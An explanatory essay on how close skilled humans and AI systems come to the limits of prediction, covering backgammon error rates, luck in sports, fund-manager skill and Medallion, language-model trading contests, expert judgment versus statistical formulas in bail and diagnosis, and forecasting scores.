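In backgammon, two players roll dice to race fifteen pieces each around a board, and can offer to double the stakes. Hugh Sconyers computed a complete solution for a variant with three pieces a side, but no one has solved the full game. Players therefore use strong neural-network programs to evaluate their moves. The program estimates the value of the position after each legal move, often by playing it out thousands of times, and records how much worse the chosen move was than the best one.

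The usual score is the average number of points lost per unforced decision, multiplied by 500, so lower is better. Players generally regard a long-run average of about 3, or 0.006 points lost per decision, as world class. Like the engine-based error counts in chess, the score measures disagreement with a program that itself makes mistakes, so the true loss may be somewhat different.

A simplified calculation converts the error rate into a chance of winning. If a game is worth one point, with no doubling, and each player makes 20 real decisions, a world-class human with an error rate of 3 gives away 20 × 0.006, or 0.12 points per game. Winning and losing are two points apart, so this lowers the human's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. A perfect player would therefore win 56 per cent of games against that human. In a best-of-nine match, the perfect player's chance of winning rises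 to 64 per cent, which still leaves the human more than one chance in three.

Luck only partly explains why this gap is so small. World-class players also make few serious errors. By the same calculation, a casual player with an error rate of 15 would lose 0.6 points per game and win only 20 per cent of games against a perfect opponent. Backgammon is thus one of the better examples for the claim that skilled humans come near the ceiling, and the evidence comes from examining their decisions.

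Counting errors also solves much of the sample-size problem. Two experts with error rates of 3 and 4 would split their games about 52 to 48, and detecting that difference from wins and losses would take 2,500 games by the formula. The program judges each decision separately, which removes the luck of the dice from the comparison, so far fewer games are enough.

### The paradox of skill in sport

In sport, a bounce or a referee's call can decide a match. As competitors become more equal in ability, luck decides more of the outcomes, even if everybody is more skilful than before. The investment writer Michael Mauboussin popularised the name "paradox of skill" for this effect, and people often apply the idea to fund managers too.

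*How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) compares the four main North American leagues using betting odds from about a decade of games. Odds are a better guide to team strength than win–loss records because they reflect what was known before each game, so luck during the game doesn't affect them. The paper estimates each team's strength week by week, then simulates games between randomly chosen teams at a neutral venue. The better team's median chance of winning was 67 per cent in basketball, 64 per cent in American football, 57 per cent in ice hockey and 56 per cent in baseball.

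Their estimates of team strength allow the paradox to be worked out in numbers. A baseball team one standard deviation better than average beats an average team 54.5 per cent of the time, which is worth about 7.4 extra wins over a season of 162 games. Luck alone would give equal teams a standard deviation of √162/2, or 6.4 wins. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so

luck's share = 6.4² / (6.4² + 7.4²) ≈ 43%

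Talent varies about 3.6 times as much in basketball as in baseball, and luck accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in an 82-game basketball season. If baseball teams became twice as similar in ability, the effect of luck would still be 6.4 wins, but the effect of skill would fall to 3.7 wins, and luck's share of the variation would rise to 75 per cent.

Leagues can reduce the effect of luck by playing more games. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the weaker team wins 44 per cent of baseball games and 37 per cent of American football games. Yet the strongest team finishes with the best record about 30 per cent of the time in both sports, because baseball teams play ten times as many games. Playoffs are too short to do the same. Lopez and colleagues calculate that baseball would need series of about 75 games in a 16-team tournament to reward the better teams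 as reliably as basketball's playoffs do.

### Why noise is not a ceiling

None of these percentages shows how well the teams play. As with grandmasters' draws, close results may mean only that the competitors are well matched. A league of evenly matched ten-year-olds would also produce results close to coin flips, even though a professional team would beat all of them.

Measuring how far competitors are from the best possible performance requires a standard from outside the group. Computer programs have provided one in backgammon and in poker, where the programs were Cepheus and Libratus. Measured against these standards, the gap is small for world-class backgammon players, probably small for professionals at limit hold'em, and large at no-limit. The amount of luck in the game did not predict the size of the gap. Baseball has no such standard, so nobody can tell from the results how much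 better a team could be.

Luck limits how much an edge helps in a single contest. A poker player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands has only about a 52 per cent chance of being ahead after the first 100. Over a million hands, the same player can expect to win 50,000 big blinds, with a standard deviation of 9,000, and is almost certain to finish ahead. A human would need many years to play that many, but a program can play at thousands of tables at once. Its main limits are the number of willing opponents and the money needed to survive a losing run.

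## Financial markets

Traders in financial markets can always find someone to trade with, unlike a poker program, which soon runs out of opponents willing to lose to it. The stakes are also far larger, so even a tiny edge could be worth a fortune, but thousands of other traders are looking for the same edge. Suppose a share costs $100 and traders learn that it will be worth $110 next week. They buy immediately and keep buying until the price is close to $110. After that, only unforeseen news moves the price, and even experts cannot tell its movements from chance.

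The efficient market hypothesis is the extreme version of this idea. Knowledge at Wharton summarizes it as the claim that prices immediately incorporate all available information. If that were strictly true, no investor, however intelligent, could use that information to beat the market except by luck.

This ceiling depends on how skilled the traders are, unlike the ceiling that chance sets on weather forecasts. Better traders make prices harder to predict, because trading on a forecast moves prices until they already reflect it. The price changes that remain are unpredictable only to people whose information and methods are no better than those of the traders already in the market.

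*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why the efficient market hypothesis cannot be exactly true. Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, investors who paid for it would earn nothing extra and would stop, and prices would then no longer reflect that information. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that markets settle at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough for investors to recover what they spend on research. An investor who can do the same research for less money than everyone else can keep the difference.

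### Separating fund managers' skill from luck

Professional fund managers are the obvious people to test. Their alpha is how much their average return exceeds that of a passive portfolio with the same exposure to the market and to broad groups of shares, such as small companies. Before costs, alpha is zero-sum across all investors, because one investor can beat the market only if another falls behind it.

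With thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by chance. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, worked out how many to expect, using 3,156 American share funds and the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006:

1. They estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from every monthly return, which left a realistic history with a true alpha of zero.
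2. They drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and used the same months for every fund. This preserved the tendency of funds to do well or badly together.
3. They estimated every fund's alpha again from the drawn months and divided it by its standard error, so that short or erratic records did not dominate the extremes.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the average spread of results with the real one.

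If managers differ only in luck, the real spread should match the simulated one. The table gives the scores from step 3.

| Position among funds | Luck alone | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |

After fees, even the fund at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than would be expected by chance if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before fees, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than luck alone would explain, so some managers were skilled and others lowered returns. Fama and French estimated that the standard deviation of true alpha across funds, before fees, was about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, only about 2.3 per cent of managers could add more than 2.5 points a year. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues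 (2017) applied the same method to British funds and found that no manager did better than would be expected by chance, even before fees.

Recent figures look similar. In the first half of 2026, 67 per cent of actively managed funds that invest in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 index, as Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*. The figure for 2025 was 79 per cent. Active funds did better in less crowded markets such as emerging markets, where only 38 per cent trailed their index. Over ten years, just 5 per cent of funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies survived and beat their passive rivals, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*.

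These counts do not prove that nobody can do better, though they are often taken as proof. Managers are measured against a price that they and their competitors set, so fees alone would leave most funds behind even if every manager were brilliant. Measuring how much a better trader could earn would require results from such a trader.

### The Medallion fund

The best candidate is Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician and former code breaker Jim Simons founded. Its computers trade on statistical patterns in prices. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that it returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year. The figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman.

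The size of the returns rules out luck, although the unbroken run of gains alone would not. Suppose that a fund without skill averages 10 per cent a year and that its annual returns have a generously high standard deviation of 40 points. Its average over 31 years would then have a standard error of about 7 points, so 66 per cent is nearly eight standard errors too high, which chance would not produce once among billions of funds. The run is weaker evidence because a fund with a 75 per cent chance of a gain each year has about one chance in 7,500 of 31 gains in a row, and there are thousands of funds.

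Borrowing enlarged Medallion's returns but does not explain them either. A fund that borrowed enough to earn 66 per cent a year from the general rise in shares would have lost everything in a year like 2008. Situational Awareness, a technology fund that had grown to $45 billion, lost 67 per cent in July 2026 after its leverage reportedly reached 400 per cent (News Anyway, *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble*, 2026). Medallion could borrow heavily because its profits were steady.

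### How a tiny edge becomes a steady profit

The fundamental law of active management explains how such a record is possible when prices are almost unpredictable:

information ratio ≈ correlation × √(number of independent bets)

The information ratio is an investor's average annual return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. It equals the correlation between the investor's forecasts and actual outcomes, multiplied by the square root of the number of independent bets made in a year. With a correlation of 0.02 and 10,000 bets, the ratio is 0.02 × 100, or 2.

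As with poker hands, the expected gain grows faster than the effect of luck as the number of bets increases. If the expected gain on each bet is 0.02 times the standard deviation of its result, then over 10,000 independent bets the expected gain is 200 times that standard deviation, while luck typically moves the total by about 100 times it.

If each bet is that a price will rise or fall, a correlation of 0.02 means being right 51 per cent of the time. The forecasts account for 0.04 per cent of the variation in prices (the square of 0.02), so anybody who scored them for accuracy would conclude that the investor was guessing. Yet an investor with an information ratio of 2 falls behind the benchmark in about one year in 44. If the benchmark is a return of zero, the chance of going 31 years without a losing year is about 49 per cent. A record like Medallion's therefore doesn't require much foresight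 about any single price.

Doubling the correlation to 0.04 would lower the unexplained variation only from 99.96 to 99.84 per cent, but it would double the profit for the same risk. A forecaster can therefore be within a fraction of a per cent of an apparent ceiling on accuracy and still make only half the possible profit.

All this depends on the bets being independent, and they rarely are. Ten thousand bets on technology shares, for example, all depend largely on how the technology sector performs. If every pair of bets has a correlation of just 0.01, luck cancels out much less, and the 10,000 bets are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, which reduces the information ratio from 2 to 0.2. Much of the skill in this kind of trading must therefore lie in finding bets that are nearly uncorrelated.

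### Why Medallion stays small

The edge per bet also has to exceed the cost of trading. For a share that typically moves 2 per cent while the investor holds it, a correlation of 0.02 is worth about 0.04 per cent, or 4 cents on every $100. A large buyer can easily lose more than that by pushing up the price before the order is complete.

Suppose a strategy earns 10 per cent on a very small sum, and each extra $1 billion lowers the return by one percentage point. It earns $250 million on $5 billion (5 per cent), $160 million on $8 billion (2 per cent) and nothing on $10 billion. In a model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, outside investors keep adding money to a good fund until its advantage disappears. Fama and French discuss this model, and their data contradict its prediction that funds cover their costs, but the mechanism gives a skilled manager a good reason to refuse money.

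Renaissance has long kept Medallion closed to outside investors. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes Zuckerman, who lists the firm's willingness to cap the fund among the reasons for its success. Without a cap, $10 million invested at the start of 1988 and growing at 66 per cent a year would have reached an implausible $67 trillion or so by the end of 2018, roughly the value of all the world's listed companies.

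The larger funds that Renaissance runs for outsiders have had ordinary results. The finance professor Bradford Cornell called them "relatively mundane", according to Institutional Investor. News Anyway reports that one of the funds, Renaissance Institutional Equities, was up 4.5 per cent for 2026 by the end of July, after losing money over the previous six months. The same firm runs all these funds, so a shortage of talent probably doesn't explain the difference.

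### An AI analyst with public information

Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues tested how much more profit human fund managers could have made. They trained a model to predict share returns from 170 variables, all from public sources (Walsh, 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). The model then adjusted the holdings of about 3,300 American funds once a quarter between 1990 and 2020, without changing each fund's level of risk or number of shares. The managers had earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter, and the model's changes added $17.1 million to that. The model beat 93 per cent of the managers.

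LeCompte notes in *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* that the model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and that the researchers retrained it each year on the data available up to then. This kept future prices out of its training, but the study was still a back-test, a simulation of how a strategy would have done in the past. The researchers knew which methods had since proved useful, so in effect they gave one investor in 1990 a modern tool that no one else had. Suzie Noh, one of the four researchers, said that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it.

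The model relied mostly on simple facts such as a company's size and how heavily its shares traded. DeHaan thinks an investment firm could have done the same work before AI by hiring enough analysts, but that the cost put firms off. If so, the profit was Grossman and Stiglitz's reward for costly research, and the model could earn it because it made the research cheap.

### Language models as traders

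Large language models have done much worse when trading on their own. In late 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in its Alpha Arena contest. Four lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists Qwen3 Max as the winner with $12,231 and GPT-5 as last with $4,126. Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in American technology shares with eight models. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said the models mistimed trades, misjudged how much to stake and traded too often.

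A simulated contest over six months of 2026 almost reversed the order. ChatGPT gained 77.8 per cent and Qwen lost 28 per cent, while the S&P 500 rose about 13 per cent (吳, 2026, *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數*). The models and markets had changed in the meantime, but luck would also produce reversals like this. A trader with an annual information ratio of 2 still has about a 35 per cent chance of falling behind the benchmark in a fortnight. With a ratio of 0.5, the expected gain over the benchmark would take 16 years to reach twice the typical effect of luck.

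Longer tests on past data create another problem, because a language model's training data may include what happened. A model trained in 2026 has already been trained on text describing how shares moved in March 2020. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) disguises the identity of the shares in a test on the Chinese market. According to Klement, in *AI cannot pick stocks*, five of the ten models beat the index, and the best returned 85.3 per cent against the index's 36.9. After the researchers removed returns from general market movements and from favouring certain types of share, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive return from choosing individual shares, of 0.2 per cent.

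Wang (2026) reached the same conclusion in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* from 91 runs of six models. None had a statistically significant alpha, and the shares they chose did no better than random shares from the same sector. When two runs of the same model differed only in their random seed, their returns were 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so the return from a single run is weak evidence of skill.

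These experiments test general-purpose models with little specialist data and poor access to markets, so their results reflect the limits of today's trading agents more than any ceiling on performance. Professional investors may get more from the same technology. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 per cent a year more than those that did not, although other kinds of fund gained nothing. The funds chose whether to adopt it, and Sheng and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the AI specialists the adopters employed.

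### How long an advantage lasts

An AI that traded better than everyone else could therefore make a great deal of money without predicting any single price much better than chance. The ceiling argument is wrong here if it infers a small total gain from a small edge on each bet. But the total gain is still limited, because the trader's own orders eventually move prices too far and competitors learn to make the same trades.

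A successful trading method can take rivals a long time to copy. Medallion kept beating the market for more than three decades while rivals with ever cheaper computers tried to imitate it, and Simons refused to explain how it worked (Fortune, 2024). Methods that outsiders can infer are worth less. *Harvard study shows AI stock trading rivals many picks* (QOSHE, 2026) reports that a model built by Lauren Cohen, Yiwen Lu and Quoc Nguyen correctly predicted the direction of 71 per cent of fund managers' trades. The trades it failed to predict were more closely linked to outperformance than those it predicted, according to Altimetry.

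Secrecy also distorts the public evidence about AI. Developers can publish a losing trading agent's results to attract attention, but they have good reason to keep a profitable agent secret. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, knows of no trading bot with a lasting edge and expects that when one succeeds, the public will not hear about it for some time.

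## Expert judgment against statistical formulas

Traders erase a pattern in prices by acting on it. Most professional predictions have no such effect. Patients, for example, do not become harder to diagnose as clinics get better at diagnosing them. So if experts overlook useful information in a case file, a better method can keep using it for decades. Psychologists have looked for such oversights since the middle of the twentieth century, usually by comparing experts with a formula that a clerk could work out by hand.

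In clinical prediction, an expert studies the facts of a case, perhaps interviews the person, and forms an overall judgment. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, for instance by adding up test scores. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, compared the two in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. He challenged his profession to produce counterexamples. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that by 1965 Meehl knew of only one, which a colleague soon disputed.

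Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anybody who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

William Grove and four colleagues combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions about health and human behaviour with those of statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate, regardless of how experienced the experts were. Experts did relatively worse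 when the evidence included an interview.

Formulas rarely do worse than experts, but their advantage is usually modest. They also need a set of similar past cases with known outcomes. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls world politics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. People still make most geopolitical forecasts.

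### Why a simple sum beats an expert

Experts are better at identifying relevant information than at combining it into a prediction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict how long they survived.

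One reason experts do worse than formulas is that they are inconsistent. An expert who sees the same file on two days may give different answers, even though nothing about the case has changed. Psychologists can remove this noise by building a model of the judge. They use regression to find the weights that best reproduce an expert's predictions, then apply the same weights to every case. The model is not fitted to the true outcomes, but it usually predicts them better than the expert does.

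Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tried random weights, fixing only the sign of each so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights, after putting all the variables on a common scale. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes in four of the studies that Dawes reports. For regression, the researchers estimated the weights on some cases and tested them on others.

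| Prediction | Experts or judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

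Random weights predicted about as well as the models of the judges, or better, so the judges' weights added little beyond the right signs. Equal weights did better still. They beat regression in three of the four rows, because regression needs many cases to find stable weights and the student studies had few. In the fourth row, with 861 psychiatric patients, regression was clearly the best method.

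(The judges in the two grade studies were themselves graduate students, so those rows say less about professionals. The 0.19 in the last row comes from an admissions committee, but only 23 of the 111 students had comparable ratings.)

Equal weights work because different sensible weights give similar predictions. Take two uncorrelated variables, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. The formula X + 2Y gives Y double weight, and 2X + Y gives X double weight. The two formulas have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores often do, the formulas correlate at 0.93.

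This also limits what greater intelligence could achieve with the same variables. Perfecting the weights gains little when almost any reasonable weights give almost the same answer. A much better predictor would have to find patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, or new facts.

The best-known exception to the success of models of the judge involved 43 bank loan officers, who tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time, and the models that imitated them 72 per cent. After another psychologist rescaled the financial ratios, which had very uneven distributions, most of the models beat their officers. Neither the officers nor the models did as well as the ratio of assets to liabilities alone, which classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly, and only nine officers did better.

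### Deciding who waits for trial in jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm that used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law directed judges to consider. The judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released did not appear.

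A fair comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. If an algorithm wants to release someone whom a judge jailed, there is no outcome to check. The researchers' solution relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 80.
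2. Start with the 90 whom the lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known.
3. Let the algorithm jail the ten of them that it rates riskiest, which leaves 80.
4. Compare how many of these 80 fail to appear with the number among the strict judges' 80.

Both groups now have the same release rate, and the comparison uses only known outcomes. The algorithm was better than the strict judges at choosing which additional defendants to jail.

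This method cannot test an algorithm that releases people whom every judge would jail. For their main estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, the algorithm could either reduce crime (their shorthand for the predicted misconduct) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

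Judges may have aims besides the one the algorithm predicts, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly, but these would not easily explain why they did worse than the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

The simulation also assumes that the algorithm makes the decision, whereas in practice it advises a judge. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the advice protected judges' reputations if a released defendant committed a violent crime. An algorithm can therefore change decisions without giving the judge new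 information, and the simulated gains do not predict the results a court would get from using one.

The hardest objection to answer is Meehl's broken-leg problem, because a judge sees the defendant in court and may jail someone for a good reason that the file does not contain. Released defendants who look similar on file would then have better outcomes than the jailed defendants would have had, and the simulated gains would be too large. Ashesh Rambachan, also using New York data, reached a more cautious figure. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his estimate that "at least 20%" of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a lower limit, so the other judges may also make such mistakes.

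#### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested directly for private information. In a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and often override it, they compared each judge's results with what the algorithm alone would have achieved at the same release rate. The overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

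The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the others and used the information in the file in much the same way. They also predicted misconduct better than a model of their own decisions, the reverse of what Dawes reports, while the less skilled judges did worse than their models. Some of the apparent noise in the best judges' decisions therefore reflected knowledge that wasn't in the file. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the less skilled ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Most judges seem to make exceptions to the statistical prediction where none are warranted.

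The result comes from a working paper on one city, but it suggests that both judges and the algorithm have room to improve. Most judges perform well below the algorithm, and the algorithm performs below what someone in the courtroom can achieve. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) also found that correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants made algorithmic predictions for New York more accurate.

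Adding more variables may by itself improve predictions very little. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### From the formula to the best possible prediction

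The ceiling argument depends on how close the formula comes to the best possible prediction, but all these contests measure only how the expert compares with the formula.

Dawes's admissions figures show the difference. If the correlations are rounded to 0.2 for the committee and 0.4 for a formula, their squares divide the variation in students' later ratings as follows:

| Part of the variation | Share |
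|---|---|
| Captured by the experts | 4% |
| Added by the formula | 12% |
| Explained by neither | 84% |

A dean dismissed the formula, saying "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that 16 per cent is better than 4, and that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the other 84 per cent. Dawes doubted anyone could, because the students were about 20 and all bright, and much of a career depends on luck.

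The results in the table are consistent with very different amounts of room for improvement. If the best possible use of the application files would explain 20 per cent of the variation, the formula has already closed three-quarters of the gap between the committee and the ceiling. If it would explain 60 per cent, the formula has closed only about a fifth of that gap.

The share of variance a predictor explains can also be a misleading measure of its value, as it is for a trader's forecasts. If a department admits the top tenth of applicants by predicted rating, and ratings follow a normal distribution, its students will on average be better than a random intake by 1.75 standard deviations times the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. This advantage is 0.35 standard deviations for the committee and 0.70 for the formula. It would be 0.78 for a predictor that explained 20 per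 cent of the variance and 1.36 for one that explained 60 per cent.

Even a crude formula beats unaided experts in many fields, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are near the limit of prediction fails for those experts. But their version of the claim allows people "simple automated tools", which would include an equal-weight formula. If people may use it, the only remaining dispute is over the unexplained part of the table.

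### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest test of how much a simple formula misses. Researchers had followed 4,242 families of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents, and had collected almost 13,000 variables by the time the children were nine. The test's organisers invited other scientists to use these data to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training.

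Each team received the outcomes for half of the families and used them to build its model. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used elaborate machine-learning methods. As a benchmark, the organisers ran a regression with only four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

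The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variation in material hardship and grades, and about 5 per cent in each of the other outcomes, which was only slightly better than the benchmark. The teams also tended to make poor predictions for the same children, so their errors depended much more on the family than on the method.

This is better evidence for a ceiling than any case of a formula beating an expert, because many skilled people tried to raise the score with different methods and ended up with about the same result. But it doesn't prove that they had reached the ceiling. They had data on about 2,100 families and six times as many variables. That is far too few families to discover a complicated pattern, so all the methods could have missed the same one.

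### Missing information and chance

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what was missing from the data. Some had children who had done much better or worse at school than the models predicted. The paper divides the error in such predictions into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error arises because researchers have too few cases, or the wrong kind of model, to find the true relation between the data and the outcome, and irreducible error is whatever remains.

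The interviews pointed to several sources of irreducible error. Some causes were missing from the data because no survey had asked about them. Others were poorly measured, as when one tick-box answer stands for a complicated relationship. Still others occurred after the data were collected, just as data recorded when a child is nine cannot include a parent's death when the child is twelve.

Better reasoning can reduce learning error, but only better measurement can deal with unasked questions and vague answers. Suppose that a stable trait accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in some outcome, and that only half of the variation in people's scores on a questionnaire reflects the trait. The best possible prediction from one score then explains 40 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, however intelligent the predictor is. With k independent questionnaires, each with a reliability of r (here 0.5), the reliability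 of the average score is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Two questionnaires raise the reliability to 0.67 and the ceiling to about 27 per cent. Ten raise them to 0.91 and 36 per cent. Predicting the other 60 per cent requires information about other causes, and some of it may depend on events that nobody could have foreseen.

Failed predictions alone rarely show how much of the remaining error is due to chance and how much to missing information. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because an agent that predicts no better from a given file may still be better at deciding what information the file should contain.

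### Language models against physicians

Diagnosis requires both abilities, since a doctor has to choose questions and tests as well as interpret the results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player begins with a short description of the patient. A second program reveals further findings only when the player asks for them, and each consultation or test has a price.

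Twenty-one American and British physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 20 per cent of their cases correctly, at a cost of nearly $3,000 per patient. OpenAI's o3, a language model released in 2025, got 79 per cent right, but its workups cost about $7,850 per patient. Microsoft then had the model play a panel of doctors who proposed diagnoses, challenged one another and watched the cost. This system got 80 per cent right for about $2,400 per patient, and almost all of the gain from the panel came from better choices about which tests to order.

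Unlike most studies of prediction, this one has a known ceiling. Hospitals had eventually established the diagnosis in every case, so a score near 100 per cent was possible with enough tests, and the physicians scored far below that. But the conditions favoured the model. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or reference works or consult colleagues, which they would normally do with a puzzling patient. The journal selects unusual cases, and none of the patients was healthy, so the study could not show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in somebody with a cold.

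In a 2025 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, with two experienced physicians, using the records of fewer than 80 ordinary patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians gave diagnoses at several stages of care, and other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. From the brief notes made on arrival, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of the patients, and the physicians did so for about half.

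The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and shrank as examinations and test results came in. This would be expected if diagnoses improve mostly because of new information and skill matters most while information is scarce. The study had so few patients that the size of the lead is uncertain, and newer models might well do better. The study graded diagnoses and did not measure whether patients recovered sooner. Both the model and the physicians worked only from the written record, so neither could use what a doctor at the bedside would notice, such as how ill the patient looked.

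## Forecasting world events and the weather

No test can reveal who will win next year's election, so people who forecast world events give probabilities. The ceiling on their accuracy depends on how much of the future anyone could infer from what is known today. Nobody has measured that ceiling directly. Researchers have instead compared forecasters with simple models, betting markets and each other, and they disagree about how much the best forecasters could still improve.

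### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The earlier formula for irreducible error gives 0.21 as the best possible average score for an event with a probability of 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.6 can expect to score 0.22.

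The floor depends on the questions. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event that is 99 per cent likely. A weak forecaster with easy questions can therefore score better than a strong one with hard questions, so comparing them is fair only if they answer the same questions. Even then, the better score does not show how much of the remaining error was avoidable.

### Markets against simple models

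The best-known evidence for a low ceiling comes from sport and film. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, with models that used only two or three facts.

To predict the final margin in more than 7,000 American football games, a model used which team was at home and how many of its last 16 games each team had won. Its predictions were typically off by 13.7 points, while the Las Vegas betting market's were off by 13.3, or 3 per cent less. In baseball, the market and a similar model had the same error to two decimal places. For the opening weekend revenue of 97 new films, predictions from a model based on the numbers of screens and web searches were typically off by a factor of about 2.0, and a market's by a factor of about 1.9. The market's error was 6 per cent smaller on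 the logarithmic scale that Goel and colleagues used. They suggested that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

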